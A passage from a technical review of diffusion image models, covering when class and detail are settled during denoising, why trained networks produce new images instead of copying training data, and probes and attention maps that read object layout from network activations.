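The point of collapse can be found by comparing volumes. The noisy versions of each training image fill a ball in the space of all possible images. At high noise, the balls overlap and cover the whole region where noisy images of this kind lie, so a noisy image could have come from many training images. The balls shrink as the noise falls, and collapse happens when their total volume drops to the volume of the region. Below that noise level, each noisy image lies in only one ball, and the ideal denoiser returns the training image at its centre. Biroli and colleagues calculate the region's volume from the entropy of the noisy images.

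For Gaussian classes whose pixels vary independently with standard deviation s, their formula amounts to

σ at collapse = s / √(n^(2/d) − 1)

where n is the number of training images and d is the number of values in each. With 50,000 images of 3,072 values, as in CIFAR-10, collapse would come at σ ≈ 12s, while the image was still mostly noise. Delaying it to σ = s would take about 10^462 training images. Real photographs vary in far fewer independent directions, so these figures exaggerate, but the number of images needed still grows exponentially with the number of directions.

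Biroli and colleagues had to train on very small sets, of 200 LSUN images or 2,000 ImageNet images, to observe collapse, because with more images their network could not reproduce the exact score at low noise. They recorded when clones began to end on the same training image and when the nearest training image last changed. The two measurements agreed with each other and the entropy criterion. Networks in ordinary use avoid collapse because they learn a smoother score than the exact one.

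### A hierarchy of choices

In most image models, a generation has to commit more than once. The image might become an animal, then a cat, then a brown cat. Li and Chen analysed this with a mixture of many groups of images, each forming a single cluster. They start with images of brown cats, add noise up to some level and then denoise. This produces brown cats again if the noise level is low, and can produce any kind of image if it is very high. They proved that for a range of levels in between, the results are close to a random sample of all cats.

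In this range, the noise is strong enough to make brown cats and other cats nearly indistinguishable, but too weak to make any kind of cat overlap with a group that isn't a cat. For Gaussian groups, the lower limit depends mainly on the largest distance between a brown cat group and any other cat group, and the upper limit on the smallest distance between a cat group and anything else. If these distances were 5 and 50, the range would run very roughly from σ = 5 to σ = 50. Generation settles on "cat" at noise levels above this range and on "brown" at levels below it. When the groups form a tree, with large distances between the main branches and smaller ones between twigs, generation settles one level after another, starting with the main branches.

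Other researchers use "critical window" for the span in which one property is decided, while Li and Chen's theorem gives the gap between one decision and the next. Li and Chen's limits are less precise than Biroli and colleagues' predictions, but they hold for a finite number of pixels and, unlike those predictions, have a full proof. In preliminary experiments with Stable Diffusion 2.1, Li and Chen also found narrow windows for properties they had picked out by eye.

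In *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024) represented a hierarchy with an artificial grammar instead of distances between clusters. In this grammar, a class expands into parts, and the parts into smaller parts, down to the visible symbols. Using an exact denoiser for the grammar, they ran the forward-backward experiment and found a narrow range of noise levels in which the class changes. They then repeated the experiment on photographs, using different layers of an image classifier to compare the simple and more abstract features of each image before and after. The abstract features stayed similar up to a certain noise level, then abruptly became dissimilar.

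If one high-level choice controls many parts of an image, as in a hierarchy of parts, then distant parts should change together near the transition. *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models* (Sclocchi, Favero and colleagues, 2024) identifies this growing distance between linked changes as what distinguishes the hierarchical account from one based on cluster distances. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports this pattern in photographs, using 344 starting images with 128 forward-backward runs each. At about 0.6 to 0.7 of the full noising time, where the class changes, correlated changes spanned the whole image, and their total amount peaked.

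### The prompt and distant context in larger models

These experiments mostly used small models or models without a prompt. In *Concurrence of Symmetry Breaking and Nonlocality Phase Transitions in Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied two diffusion transformers: DiT-XL, Peebles and Xie's largest model, which takes an ImageNet class label, and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, which takes a text prompt. They asked whether the model needs its prompt at the same steps as it needs information from distant parts of the image.

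To remove distant information, the researchers limited attention in already trained models, without retraining them, so that each image token could draw only on image tokens within a chosen radius. In Stable Diffusion 3, they left the connections to the text intact, so the limited model still received the full prompt. Information can still travel beyond the radius by passing through several layers, so the limit restricts distant information but doesn't block it completely.

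In the forward-backward experiment, images were denoised without a prompt and a classifier checked the results. Classification errors jumped near t = 0.5 for DiT-XL and very close to t = 1 for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. When the attention radius was limited, the jump came at lower noise, and it moved towards the full model's threshold as the radius grew. The average squared error per pixel rose smoothly throughout, so it would not have revealed the change of class.

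They then gave DiT-XL the label during only a tenth of the noise range and varied where that interval fell. Errors were lowest when it began at about t = 0.4. In a similar test, they used full attention in one interval and limited attention elsewhere, and the best interval was centred near t = 0.4. When attention was limited throughout, a request for a golden retriever produced several small dogs that merged into each other. The need for the label and the need for distant context therefore peaked together, near the class threshold. In Stable Diffusion 3, both needs also peaked together, close to t = 1.

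Zhang and colleagues attribute Stable Diffusion 3's higher threshold to the model's strength, which lets it recover the class through more noise, and they predict that stronger models in general will have higher thresholds. But the same t means different amounts of noise in the two models. DiT-XL uses Ho and colleagues' schedule, on which there is about 3.4 times as much noise as image at t = 0.5. Stable Diffusion 3 uses rectified flow, which reaches the same ratio at t = 0.77. Its test images were also twice as wide as DiT-XL's, which by Biroli and colleagues' rule would double the critical ratio and bring the threshold to about t = 0.87. At least part of the gap between the models may therefore come from the schedule and image size rather than model quality.

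A second kind of measurement gave a different result for DiT-XL. At each noise level, Zhang and colleagues measured how much the score changed when they removed the label and, separately, when they limited attention. Both changes peaked near t = 0.2, well below the class threshold of 0.5. They interpret this as DiT-XL wastefully using the label and distant context at late steps, when the class no longer depends on them, but they did not test this explanation.

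The choice of units offers another explanation. A change in the score changes the predicted clean image by σ²/α times as much. On Ho and colleagues' schedule, this factor is about 0.4 at t = 0.2 and 3.3 at t = 0.5, so the same difference in score means about eight times as much difference in the predicted image at t = 0.5 as at t = 0.2. The effect of the label on the score could therefore peak at t = 0.2 even if its effect on the predicted image is largest at an earlier step of generation. However, Zhang and colleagues measured the differences in latents, and they note that a difference in latents produces a larger difference in pixels near the clean end. That would instead make the label's effect on the image larger at later steps.

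### Why class and context should coincide

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breakdown of Local Denoising as Semantic Speciation*, offer a theoretical reason for the match. Suppose a dataset contains zebras and leopards. Stripes in one corner of a picture predict stripes in the opposite corner, because both depend on the species. Now consider denoising one small patch with the help of its immediate surroundings:

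- At low noise, the surroundings already reveal the species, so distant parts of the image have little to add.
- At very high noise, even the whole image does not reveal the species, so distant parts cannot supply it.
- In between, the whole image reveals the species but the surroundings don't. Only here does the denoiser need distant context to find out which animal it is drawing.

Their proof measures the need for distant context by conditional mutual information, which is the information the distant part adds about the patch once the surroundings are known. The proof depends on an assumption they call the common-cause hypothesis, that knowing the image's class removes at least a fixed fraction of this information at every noise level. As noise increases, the class becomes uncertain first from the surroundings alone and finally from the whole image. If the hypothesis holds, the denoiser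 needs distant context only within this range of noise levels.

Liu and colleagues looked for evidence in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium with 64 scenes, each described at three lengths. Limiting attention changed the model's output 20.7% less with a short description than with none, 23.4% less with a medium one and 24.4% less with a long one. This fits the hypothesis, but more than three quarters of the effect remained even with the long descriptions of 35 to 39 words, so much of the dependence between distant regions must come from something other than what the text described. They acknowledge that limiting attention is only a stand-in for the quantity in the proof, and that the test does not directly establish the hypothesis. The theorem also becomes weaker as the fraction that the label explains gets smaller, because even slight uncertainty about the class then has to be counted as part of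 the range.

A second experiment tested whether local information about the class disappears first. It applied the forward-backward procedure to one image from each of 100 ImageNet classes, using the whole image, a crop of 128 by 128 pixels and a crop of 64 by 64. As the noise increased, the smallest crop lost its resemblance to the original first and the whole image last. But the crops were enlarged to the model's usual size, so they differed from the whole images on which the model was trained.

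### How well the assumptions fit real models

The theories are most reliable when classes lie far apart. Biroli and colleagues used ImageNet images of pandas and seashores, which differ in colour and layout across the whole frame. Pictures of cats and dogs on the same sofa differ much less, and pictures within each class vary widely in lighting and pose.

The two-value example shows the effect of such variation. If the classes still centre on −1 and +1 but each has standard deviation s, the single valley splits at σ = √(1 − s²), while the rule based on the largest component predicts √(1 + s²). The two values are almost equal when s = 0.1, but they are 0.6 and 1.28 when s = 0.8, and the valley never splits when s is above 1. In a varied collection of photographs, the largest component may be overall brightness, which has little to do with the kind of object. The covariance rule should then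 fail to predict when the class is settled, even if there is still a clear threshold in the forward-backward experiment.

Assuming exact scores is less of a problem for speciation than for collapse, because speciation happens at fairly high noise, where Wang and Vastola found that trained networks closely follow a simple formula. Small errors in the score could still matter, because the sampler amplifies them near the split. Biroli and colleagues warn that a score smoother than the exact one could produce realistic images of each class in the wrong proportions.

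In theory, the change becomes sharper as the number of dimensions, d, grows, but only slowly. For two Gaussian classes, the chance that clones agree falls from about 97% to 60% as the noise grows fourfold, whatever the number of pixels. The time before speciation does grow with dimension, but only as half the logarithm of d in Biroli and colleagues' units. At d = 3,072 the fourfold range still takes up about a third of that time, and at d = 12,288 about 30%. On the rectified-flow scale, the change looks sharper for large images because high noise levels are packed closely together near t = 1. Zhang and colleagues say they cannot give the width of the critical window in the models they tested.

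The theories also mostly describe generation without a prompt, where the model reaches a class by itself. Zhang and colleagues compare a prompt under classifier-free guidance to an external magnetic field, which tilts the energy so that one valley is deeper from the start. A prompt for a cat removes the choice between cat and dog but leaves the breed, pose and background open. Those choices may have their own critical windows, and a class threshold measured without a prompt does not give their timing. Experiments that switch prompts during generation can test that timing more directly.

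## Why denoising yields new images instead of copies

A denoiser that fits a finite training set exactly can only reproduce its training images. Diffusion models usually generate new images, so their networks must differ usefully from the denoiser with the lowest training loss.

### The denoiser that copies

In Karras and colleagues' formulation, the best-fitting denoiser has an exact formula for any noisy image x:

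predicted clean image = Σ wᵢxᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

The xᵢ are the training images, the weights wᵢ add up to 1, and ‖x − xᵢ‖² is the squared distance between two images, or the sum of their squared pixel differences. This is the optimal empirical denoiser, where "empirical" means that it treats the training set as if no other images existed.

Suppose two training images are at squared distances of 10 and 14 from the noisy image. At σ² = 10, the exponents are −0.5 and −0.7, which gives weights of 0.55 and 0.45, so the prediction is a blend. At σ² = 0.5, the exponents are −10 and −14, which gives weights of 0.98 and 0.02, so the prediction is almost exactly the first image. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2025) describes the resulting feedback, in which the sample moves closer to one training image, raising that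 image's weight and pulling the sample closer still.

With real images, one training image gets nearly all the weight while the noise is still heavy, because the evidence adds up over thousands of pixel values. Dodson, Gao and colleagues (*Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle*, 2026) derived a noise level below which the original of a noisy training image almost certainly gets a weight of at least 0.95. For 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, this level averaged σ = 2.25, a noise standard deviation larger than the whole range of pixel values (−1 to 1).

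### Where trained networks differ

In *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* (2024), Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and colleagues compared this formula, the optimal empirical denoiser, with two U-Nets and two transformers trained on CIFAR-10. They tested them on training images with noise added at 150 levels. All four networks stayed close to the optimal denoiser at high and low noise, but differed from it substantially between about σ = 0.3 and σ = 10. The networks differed from it in similar ways, so neither chance nor the design of the U-Net can be the main cause.

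The agreement at low noise is less impressive than it looks, because both the network and the optimal empirical denoiser can easily recover the original from a slightly noisy training image. In *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) added noise to CIFAR-10 images from outside the training set. The network removed the noise and kept most of each picture's coarse structure, while the optimal empirical denoiser returned the nearest training image.

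At low noise, the noisy examples used in training all lie very close to training images. The loss therefore barely constrains what a network does with a slightly noisy picture of something else, so the network can fit its training data well without turning such a picture into the nearest training image. This does not explain why the network's output for such a picture is sensible.

### Combining patches from different images

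Kamb and Ganguli's explanation starts with two limits on convolutional networks. The first is locality, which means that each output pixel depends only on a patch of the input around it. The second is equivariance, which means that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount. They then derived the denoiser with the lowest training loss among all those that obey these limits.

- With equivariance alone, the result is the optimal empirical denoiser for a training set that also contains every shifted copy of every image. It can only produce shifted copies.
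- With locality alone, the result is the local score machine. Each pixel gets its own set of weights, based on how closely the patch around it matches the patch at the same position in each training image. The prediction for the pixel is the weighted average of the centre pixels of those training patches.
- With both limits, the result is the equivariant local score machine, which compares each patch with training patches from every position.

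The two images above show how locality can produce something new. Suppose the first image's squared distance of 10 comes from 2 in the left half and 8 in the right, and the second image's 14 comes from 8 in the left and 6 in the right. At σ² = 0.5, the whole-image formula gives the first image a weight of 0.98. If each half has its own weights, the first image gets a weight of 0.998 in the left half, but the second image gets 0.88 in the right half. The prediction then mostly combines the left half of the first image with the right half of the second.

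In the local machines, every pixel has its own patch and neighbouring patches overlap, so patches can't be combined arbitrarily. Kamb and Ganguli proved that if the sampler converges, each pixel of the finished image equals the centre of the training patch that most resembles the patch around it. In their simplest example, the training set is one all-black and one all-white image, and patches are 3 by 3 pixels. The optimal empirical denoiser could produce only those two images, but a local machine can produce any arrangement of black and white in which every pixel has the majority colour of its own patch. A black line one pixel wide breaks this rule, because each of its pixels has six white pixels in its patch and only three black ones, but a stripe two pixels wide satisfies it. In a picture 32 pixels wide whose edges wrap around, nearly five million patterns of vertical stripes alone satisfy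 the rule.

Structure can extend beyond one patch over many steps, because each patch responds to neighbours that have already responded to theirs. In *Information spreading in diffusion models from effective field theory*, Neogi and Iqbal (2026) found that in small convolutional models, the statistical dependence between two distant points grows as a simple model of Brownian motion predicts.

### Predicting individual images

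The local machines need no training, but they need a patch size for each noise level. Kamb and Ganguli measured this size in trained networks and found that it shrinks during generation, to less than about five pixels at late steps. They then gave a machine and a network the same starting noise and compared the finished pictures using r², the share of the variation in the network's pixel values that the machine's prediction accounts for. A perfect prediction has an r² of 1.

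The headline medians, each for the best-matching network, are 0.95 for CIFAR-10, 0.94 for FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing), 0.94 for MNIST digits and 0.96 for CelebA faces. The paper's detailed results give lower figures of at most 0.90 for CIFAR-10 and 0.93 for FashionMNIST. By either set of figures, the machines predicted the networks' pictures far better than the optimal empirical denoiser did.

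Kamb and Ganguli also predicted the networks' mistakes. Networks trained on FashionMNIST sometimes draw trousers with three legs or tops with three arms, and the equivariant local machine often draws the same ones from the same noise. They attribute these mistakes to the small patches used at late steps, because one part of the picture turns into a leg without any information about how many legs there already are.

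A pixel's position in the image also matters. Most convolutional networks surround the image with zeros, which provides information about position near the border, and the equivariant machine needs a correction for this. On CelebA, the machine without equivariance predicted the U-Net's output better than the equivariant one did. A U-Net can use information from the whole image, including its borders, so its output at each pixel can depend on where that pixel is. This helps with faces, since eyes and mouths appear in much the same places in every picture.

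All these networks were purely convolutional and made small images without prompts. Most image models also use attention, which isn't local. When Kamb and Ganguli tested the same theory on a CIFAR-10 U-Net with attention, its predictions matched the network's outputs with a median r² of 0.77 over 100 images, compared with 0.48 for the optimal empirical denoiser. In the largest group of these images, the network seemed to turn the jumble of patches predicted by the theory into a recognisable object against a smoother background. Kamb and Ganguli have no quantitative theory of how attention does this.

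### Why a network would work locally

A transformer has no built-in limit on how far information can travel across an image, yet the two transformers that Niedoba and colleagues tested differed from the optimal empirical denoiser in the same way as the U-Nets. To see how far information does travel, the researchers measured how strongly each output pixel responds to a small change in each input pixel. In one of the U-Nets, half of the total response fell within a square of 3 by 3 pixels at noise level σ = 0.03, and within a square of 13 by 13 at σ = 30. They report consistent results for the other networks.

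They explain that local estimates are usually good enough during training, for much the same reason as in Liu and colleagues' zebra example. At low noise, a patch is often enough to identify the original training image, and at very high noise even the whole picture can't identify it. Local and whole-image estimates differ mainly at middle noise levels, which is also where trained networks differ from the optimal empirical denoiser.

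During generation, the noisy image is no longer a training image with noise added. Different patches may then match different training images, so a local rule that worked almost perfectly in training produces a new picture. Niedoba and colleagues checked this on noisy images produced during generation. Below a noise level of about σ = 3, patch averages predicted the network's output better than the optimal empirical denoiser.

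### Does locality come from the data or the network?

Lukoianov and colleagues argue that locality comes from correlations between pixels in the training images, rather than from convolution. They start from the Wiener filter, the best linear denoiser.

Two pixels, each with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9 between them, are enough to show the idea. The Wiener filter estimates the first pixel as a weighted sum of both noisy values. At σ = 1, the weights are 0.37 for the first pixel and 0.28 for the second, so the second counts about three quarters as much. At σ = 0.1, the weights are 0.95 and 0.04. If the correlation were zero, the second pixel would have no weight at any noise level.

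This calculation does not use the distance between pixels. In a varied set of photographs, nearby pixels are strongly correlated and distant ones are not, so the filter relies mainly on nearby pixels, and on a smaller area as the noise falls. In CelebA-HQ, a set of centred portraits, the two eyes are correlated although they are far apart, so the filter connects them. Lukoianov and colleagues found that networks trained on these portraits do the same.

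They also edited the training images, too slightly for a person to notice, to introduce correlations between distant pixels, and the trained networks developed the corresponding long-range connections. This is better evidence of the data's influence than the match on ordinary photographs, where convolution and the data both favour locality and either could be responsible.

Their benchmarks also weaken the case for patches as an explanation. The plain Wiener filter matched the outputs of trained U-Nets at least as well as the earlier patch-based models did, and Kamb and Ganguli's machine matched them best when it used regions derived from the Wiener filter instead of square patches. High pixel agreement is therefore limited evidence that a network assembles pieces of particular training images, because the Wiener filter can also score well using only the mean and covariance of the training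 data.

But correlations in the data cannot by themselves explain why networks don't copy. The optimal empirical denoiser is computed from the same images, with the same correlations, and it copies them. The Wiener filter avoids copying only because it has to be linear. Something about a network's design, size or training must likewise keep it away from the optimal solution. Lukoianov and colleagues leave some room for this in the later version of their paper, where they say that the architecture influences image quality but that its main role is to capture the locality already present in the data.

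### Same faces, different networks

Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, trained several versions of a U-Net on the same 1,000 CelebA faces and started them all from the same noise. A U-Net shrinks the image at each pooling stage, so more stages let each output pixel depend on a wider area.

| Version of the U-Net | Generated pictures |
|---|---|
| Three pooling stages (standard) | Fairly realistic new faces |
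| Four pooling stages | Mostly copies of training images |
| Two pooling stages | Highly distorted faces |
| Three stages, fewer channels | Blurred faces |
| Three stages, edges that wrap around | Faces that ignore position |

Data statistics can't explain these differences, because the data never changed. Locality can't explain all of them either, since the standard version and the last two draw on an area of the same size. Levine and Weiss conclude that a diffusion model succeeds only when the biases of its architecture suit the images it is meant to produce.

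The experiment used few images, and the descriptions come from looking at samples rather than measuring how often they were copies. An extra pooling stage usually adds layers as well as widening the area, so the copying in the second row may be partly due to greater capacity. Another of their experiments also suggests that capacity matters. In a fully connected network, where every output pixel can depend on every input pixel, a hidden layer of 1,000 units led to copies of the 1,000 training images. Layers of 500 and 100 units gave new faces with less detail, so a network can avoid copying without being local.

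Mathematical results suggest that the architecture determines which statistics the model can use, while the training images supply their values. A linear denoiser generates a Gaussian with the mean and covariance of the training data, whatever else the data contain. If the denoiser is a polynomial of degree d, the training data affect its output only through averages of products of up to 2d pixel values.

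Another paper from the same month brings the patch models under one formula. Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood (2026), in *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections*, replace the squared distance in the optimal empirical denoiser with

Σ qⱼ(xⱼ − xᵢⱼ)²

where j runs over pixels and qⱼ is the importance of pixel j. If every q is 1, this is the ordinary distance and the denoiser copies. If q is 1 inside a square and 0 outside, it gives a local score machine, and Lukoianov and colleagues' version uses regions derived from the Wiener filter. Each output pixel or patch can have its own set of q values.

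All three earlier models gave each pixel a value of either zero or one, so pixels inside the patch counted fully and those outside didn't count. Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood allowed values in between and adjusted them to imitate a trained network on CIFAR-10. The error fell for all three models, most at middle noise levels, where it had been largest. The new values describe the function that the network computes more accurately, but they don't explain why training arrives at that function, because they were fitted to a trained network.

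### Networks trained on different images

If networks learn general properties of photographs instead of individual pictures, two networks trained on different photographs of the same kind should behave alike. Models trained on separate parts of a dataset do often produce strikingly similar images from the same starting noise. *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models* (Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan, 2026) credits Kadkhodaie and colleagues, among others, with first showing this.

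Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with two sets of 30,000 faces, at 32 by 32 pixels, that had no images in common. They trained a U-Net and a diffusion transformer on each set and used a deterministic sampler. Over 512 starting points, the images generated by networks trained on different sets were closer to each other than to their nearest training images. Copying from separate training sets cannot explain this similarity.

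The linear formula predicts much of this. The sets of 30,000 faces have almost the same mean and covariance, so the two Gaussian models turn the same noise into nearly identical pictures, which also resemble the networks' pictures. When Wang and colleagues divided the faces so that the means or variances differed, the networks agreed much less. However, the pictures closest to the Gaussian prediction were only slightly more consistent between networks than the rest, with a correlation of 0.24. Matching covariances therefore seem necessary for two networks to agree, but they leave much of the variation in agreement from picture to picture unexplained.

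Agreement between denoisers trained on separate sets of images also depends on the amount of data, and fine detail needs the most. A thousand images of 3,072 numbers each can vary along at most 1,000 independent directions. If the true variance were the same in every direction, a linear denoiser fitted to them would keep on average only about a third of a nearly noiseless value, when it should keep almost all of it. Wang and colleagues show that, on average, having too little data has the same effect as overstating the noise level given to the denoiser, which then removes weak components as if they were noise. In photographs these components are mostly fine detail, and linear denoisers trained on separate sets of faces disagree most about them at low noise.

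### Why copying comes late in training

A network with enough capacity may still learn to copy training images if it trains for long enough. According to earlier work summarised in *Sparsely Supervised Diffusion* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model first learns low-frequency patterns that also hold for new images, and only later begins to fit individual training images.

The first phase has a simple counterpart in linear denoisers. When gradient descent trains a linear denoiser, the multiplier for a direction of variance λ approaches its best value at a rate proportional to λ + σ², where σ² is the noise variance. At low noise, the model learns a direction with variance 100 about 100 times as fast as one with variance 1. Broad shapes and colours correspond to high-variance directions, so the model learns them first.

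Copying requires a much steeper function. In the two-value example, when σ = 0.1, the optimal prediction tanh(x/σ²) changes 100 times as fast as its input near x = 0. A network that copies thousands of images needs a sharp switch like this between each image and its neighbours. It is plausible that networks learn these switches slowly, and that more training images delay copying because there are more switches to learn.

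Researchers disagree about how much the randomness of training contributes. Dodson and colleagues cite one study that credits the random noise in the training examples with preventing an exact fit. A later study disputes this, because over a wide range of noise levels each noisy training image has essentially one possible original. The correct answer therefore has little randomness, yet networks still generalise.

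A method from Zhao and colleagues shows that the course of training can matter a great deal. At each training step, they compute the loss on a random selection of pixels and ignore the rest, which can be up to 98% of the image. With 10,000 CelebA faces, this lowered the FID from 13.72 to 5.10, and they report less memorisation on small datasets. Because the selection is random, it only multiplies the average loss by a constant, which leaves the optimal empirical denoiser unchanged. Any benefit must therefore come from how training proceeds or when it stops.

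Zhao and colleagues suspect that models generate extra limbs because they learn accidental correlations from a limited number of images, whereas Kamb and Ganguli blame too little communication between distant parts of the image. Both explanations could be true, for different models or at different noise levels.

### The noise levels at which copying arises

Dodson and colleagues asked which noise levels make a trained network copy its training images. They trained one network on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and another on 1,000. They counted a generated picture as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. By this test, 92.2% of the pictures from the network trained on 1,000 images were copies, compared with none from the network trained on 50,000.

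They then generated pictures with one network but switched to the other for part of the noise range.

| Noise range of the switch | 1,000-image network, switching to the other | 50,000-image network, switching to the other |
|---|---|---|
| No switch | 92.2% copies | 0% copies |
| σ above 8.4 | 93.0% | 0% |
| σ from 0.14 to 8.4 | 0% | 92.2% |
| σ below 0.14 | 91.0% | 0% |

Only the middle range determines whether the result is a copy. On Ho and colleagues' schedule, this range would run from about t = 0.65 down to t = 0.04, which is more than half of the noise times.

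In a separate test, Dodson and colleagues added noise to images that neither network had seen and denoised them in a single step. The output of the 1,000-image network met the test for memorisation most often between σ = 1.1 and σ = 5.3, but only about 26% of the time. At very low noise, the rate fell almost to zero, whereas the rate for the optimal empirical denoiser for the same 1,000 images approached 100% below σ = 0.3. A model can therefore copy nearly every time it generates a picture and still be far from the optimal empirical denoiser at low noise.

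Dodson and colleagues explain the three ranges with two quantities. One is the largest weight in the optimal empirical denoiser, which measures how strongly the training target points to a single image. The other is coverage, the share of the space around unseen images that the noisy training images reach.

At high noise, the noisy training images cover a wide range of inputs, but the weights are spread over many images, so the network learns something close to the linear formula. At low noise, the target is a single image, but the noisy training images stay close to their originals, so the network learns to return a training image only when its input is already near one. In the middle range, one image has most of the weight, and the noisy training images also reach the inputs a new generation passes through. What the network learns there can pull a generation towards a training image, and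 the low-noise steps then only clean up the copy. Dodson and colleagues report that training less on these middle noise levels greatly reduced copying while preserving image quality.

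## What can be read from the network before the image is visible

The predicted clean image at an early step is a blur, but it can contain faint traces of later detail. In the Gaussian formula, the prediction at σ = 10 contains a tenth of the final value of a component with variance 1. This is too faint for a person to see, but multiplying it by ten gives the final value. A model trained on many generation runs can learn how much to magnify each component. The denoiser's activations might make these details even easier to recover.

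Researchers train simple probes, or more complex models, to predict properties of the finished image from the network's activations at a given step. A simple probe gives stronger evidence that the network computed the property, because a complex model could be computing it instead. With a deterministic sampler, the noisy latent and the prompt determine the final image, so a powerful enough model could in principle carry out the remaining steps and predict every property correctly.

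### Depth and objects from a linear probe

In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) used linear probes, about the simplest way to read information from a network, on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They generated 1,000 images in 15 steps each and kept the 617 that suited the test. Generated scenes have no true depth measurements, so the researchers used one existing vision model to estimate the relative depth of each pixel in the finished images and another to outline the most eye-catching object. They trained the probes on 246 images and tested them on the other 371.

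The probes use activations from self-attention layers, in which locations in the image exchange information with each other. Some of these layers have 1,280 activations at each location in a 16-by-16 grid. To estimate depth, the probe multiplies each activation at a location by its own learned weight and adds up the results, using the same set of weights at every location. The outline probe does this twice, with one set of weights for "object" and one for "background". Chen and colleagues trained a separate probe for every layer and step.

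The score for outlines is the Dice coefficient, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas, so 1 is a perfect match. The score for depth is the root mean squared error, where lower is better.

| Source of activations | Outline, step 5 | Outline, step 15 | Depth error, step 5 | Depth error, step 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoiser | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Autoencoder | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
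| Denoiser with random weights | not given | 0.30 | not given | 0.95 |

After a third of the steps, the probe recovered the outline almost as well as at the end. The random network, used as a control, received the same latents but scored low, which shows that the probe depends on something the denoiser learned in training.

Chen and colleagues also ran the two labelling models on images decoded at each step. The depth model failed until step 11, and the outline model detected nothing in the early images, although a probe could outline the object at step 2. This comparison favors the probes, because the images were decoded from the noisy latents rather than the cleaner predicted ones.

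To test whether the network uses this information, they shifted each outline by 90 to 120 pixels in both directions and adjusted the activations during the first five steps until the probe's output matched the shifted outline. The prompt and starting noise stayed the same. Over 1,855 trials, the median Dice score between the shifted outline and the object in the new image was 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the unedited image. A similar edit to depth in the first three steps cut the median error from 1.02 to 0.63. The baseline is no edit rather than an equally large random edit, though a random edit would be unlikely to move an object to a chosen place.

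Chen and colleagues report that edits at later steps could not effectively move the object. Its position can still be read with the probe at step 15 as accurately as at any earlier step, so a property can remain readable after editing it no longer effectively changes the image.

### Maps that tie words to regions

Making attention maps does not require training a separate model, because the network already computes the weights. In *What the DAAM*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022) turned the cross-attention weights of Stable Diffusion 2.0 into one map per word of the prompt. Their method, DAAM, enlarges each layer's weights for a word to the size of the image, then adds them up over all layers, all 30 steps and all attention heads (the parallel attention operations within a layer). The best-performing version assigns a pixel to a word if the pixel's total is at least 40% of the highest total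 on that word's map.

"What the DAAM: Interpreting Stable Diffusion Using Cross Attention" compared its maps for nouns with hand-drawn outlines on 100 images generated from ordinary captions. The score was intersection over union, the shared area divided by the combined area. DAAM averaged 64.8% on common object types, compared with 20.4% for marking the whole image and 84.0% for the best model trained on such outlines. Human raters judged the maps for nouns, verbs and adjectives about "good", and those for numerals and adverbs closer to "fair".

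Overlap between the maps also correlated with a familiar failure, in which a prompt for a giraffe and a zebra produces only one of them. Across 1,000 prompts for two objects, both appeared in 72 to 78% of images when their maps overlapped little, but in only 10 to 36% when they overlapped heavily. It is unclear whether the overlap causes the failure or results from it, since both words may end up attending to the only animal in the picture.

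An experiment with adjectives came closer to a causal test. Tang and colleagues held the attention weights fixed and changed "rusty" to "wooden" in a prompt about a shovel in a clean shed, and the shed turned wooden as well. The map for "rusty" extended far beyond the shovel, so the adjective's information could have reached the shed directly. But the text encoder mixes information between words, so it could also have reached the shed through the vector for "shed".

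DAAM adds up the attention maps from all steps, so it cannot show when a word affects a region. *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) compares the maps of different words at each step. DAAM also treats all attention heads alike, whereas *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) uses scores for how strongly each head responds to a given visual concept.

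In newer transformers such as Flux and Stable Diffusion 3, image and text tokens pass through attention together, and the text tokens change from layer to layer. *ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025) adds tokens for concepts such as "dragon" or "sky". These tokens take in information from the image but pass none back, so the picture stays the same and the concepts need not be in the prompt. The method takes the dot product of each image patch's attention output with each concept's, then applies a softmax across the concepts. If these are the only two concepts, a patch that scores 2 for "dragon" and 0 for "sky" gets 88% for "dragon" and 12% for "sky".

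They tested this on Flux-Schnell with real photographs whose objects people had outlined. The table gives intersection over union in percent.

| Method | One main object | Several kinds of object |
|---|---|---|
| ConceptAttention | 71.0 | 51.4 |
| Flux's own attention weights | 59.9 | 27.0 |
| DAAM on SDXL | 64.6 | 11.0 |

The attention output probably works better than the weights because a weight measures only how much a token contributes to a location, while the output also reflects what the token contains.

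These results don't show when an object's place is settled during generation, because Helbling and colleagues tested the method on finished photographs with noise added. It worked best at timestep 500 of 1,000, a noise level at which much of the photograph remains. A good map also can't show that Flux uses a concept to make the picture, because the concept tokens have no influence on the picture.

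### Classifiers by layer and noise level

Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram (2025), in *Revelio*, also started from noisy photographs, but they gave the models an empty prompt, so the text could not supply the answer. They trained small convolutional classifiers to name the breed of a cat or dog from the activations of a single layer. These are the accuracies at two noise levels:

| Model and layer | t = 0.025 | t = 0.2 |
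|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, bottleneck | 70.0% | 68.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, second upsampling block | 88.6% | 86.9% |
| Diffusion transformer, block 10 | 87.5% | 80.9% |
| Diffusion transformer, block 14 | 88.6% | 83.0% |

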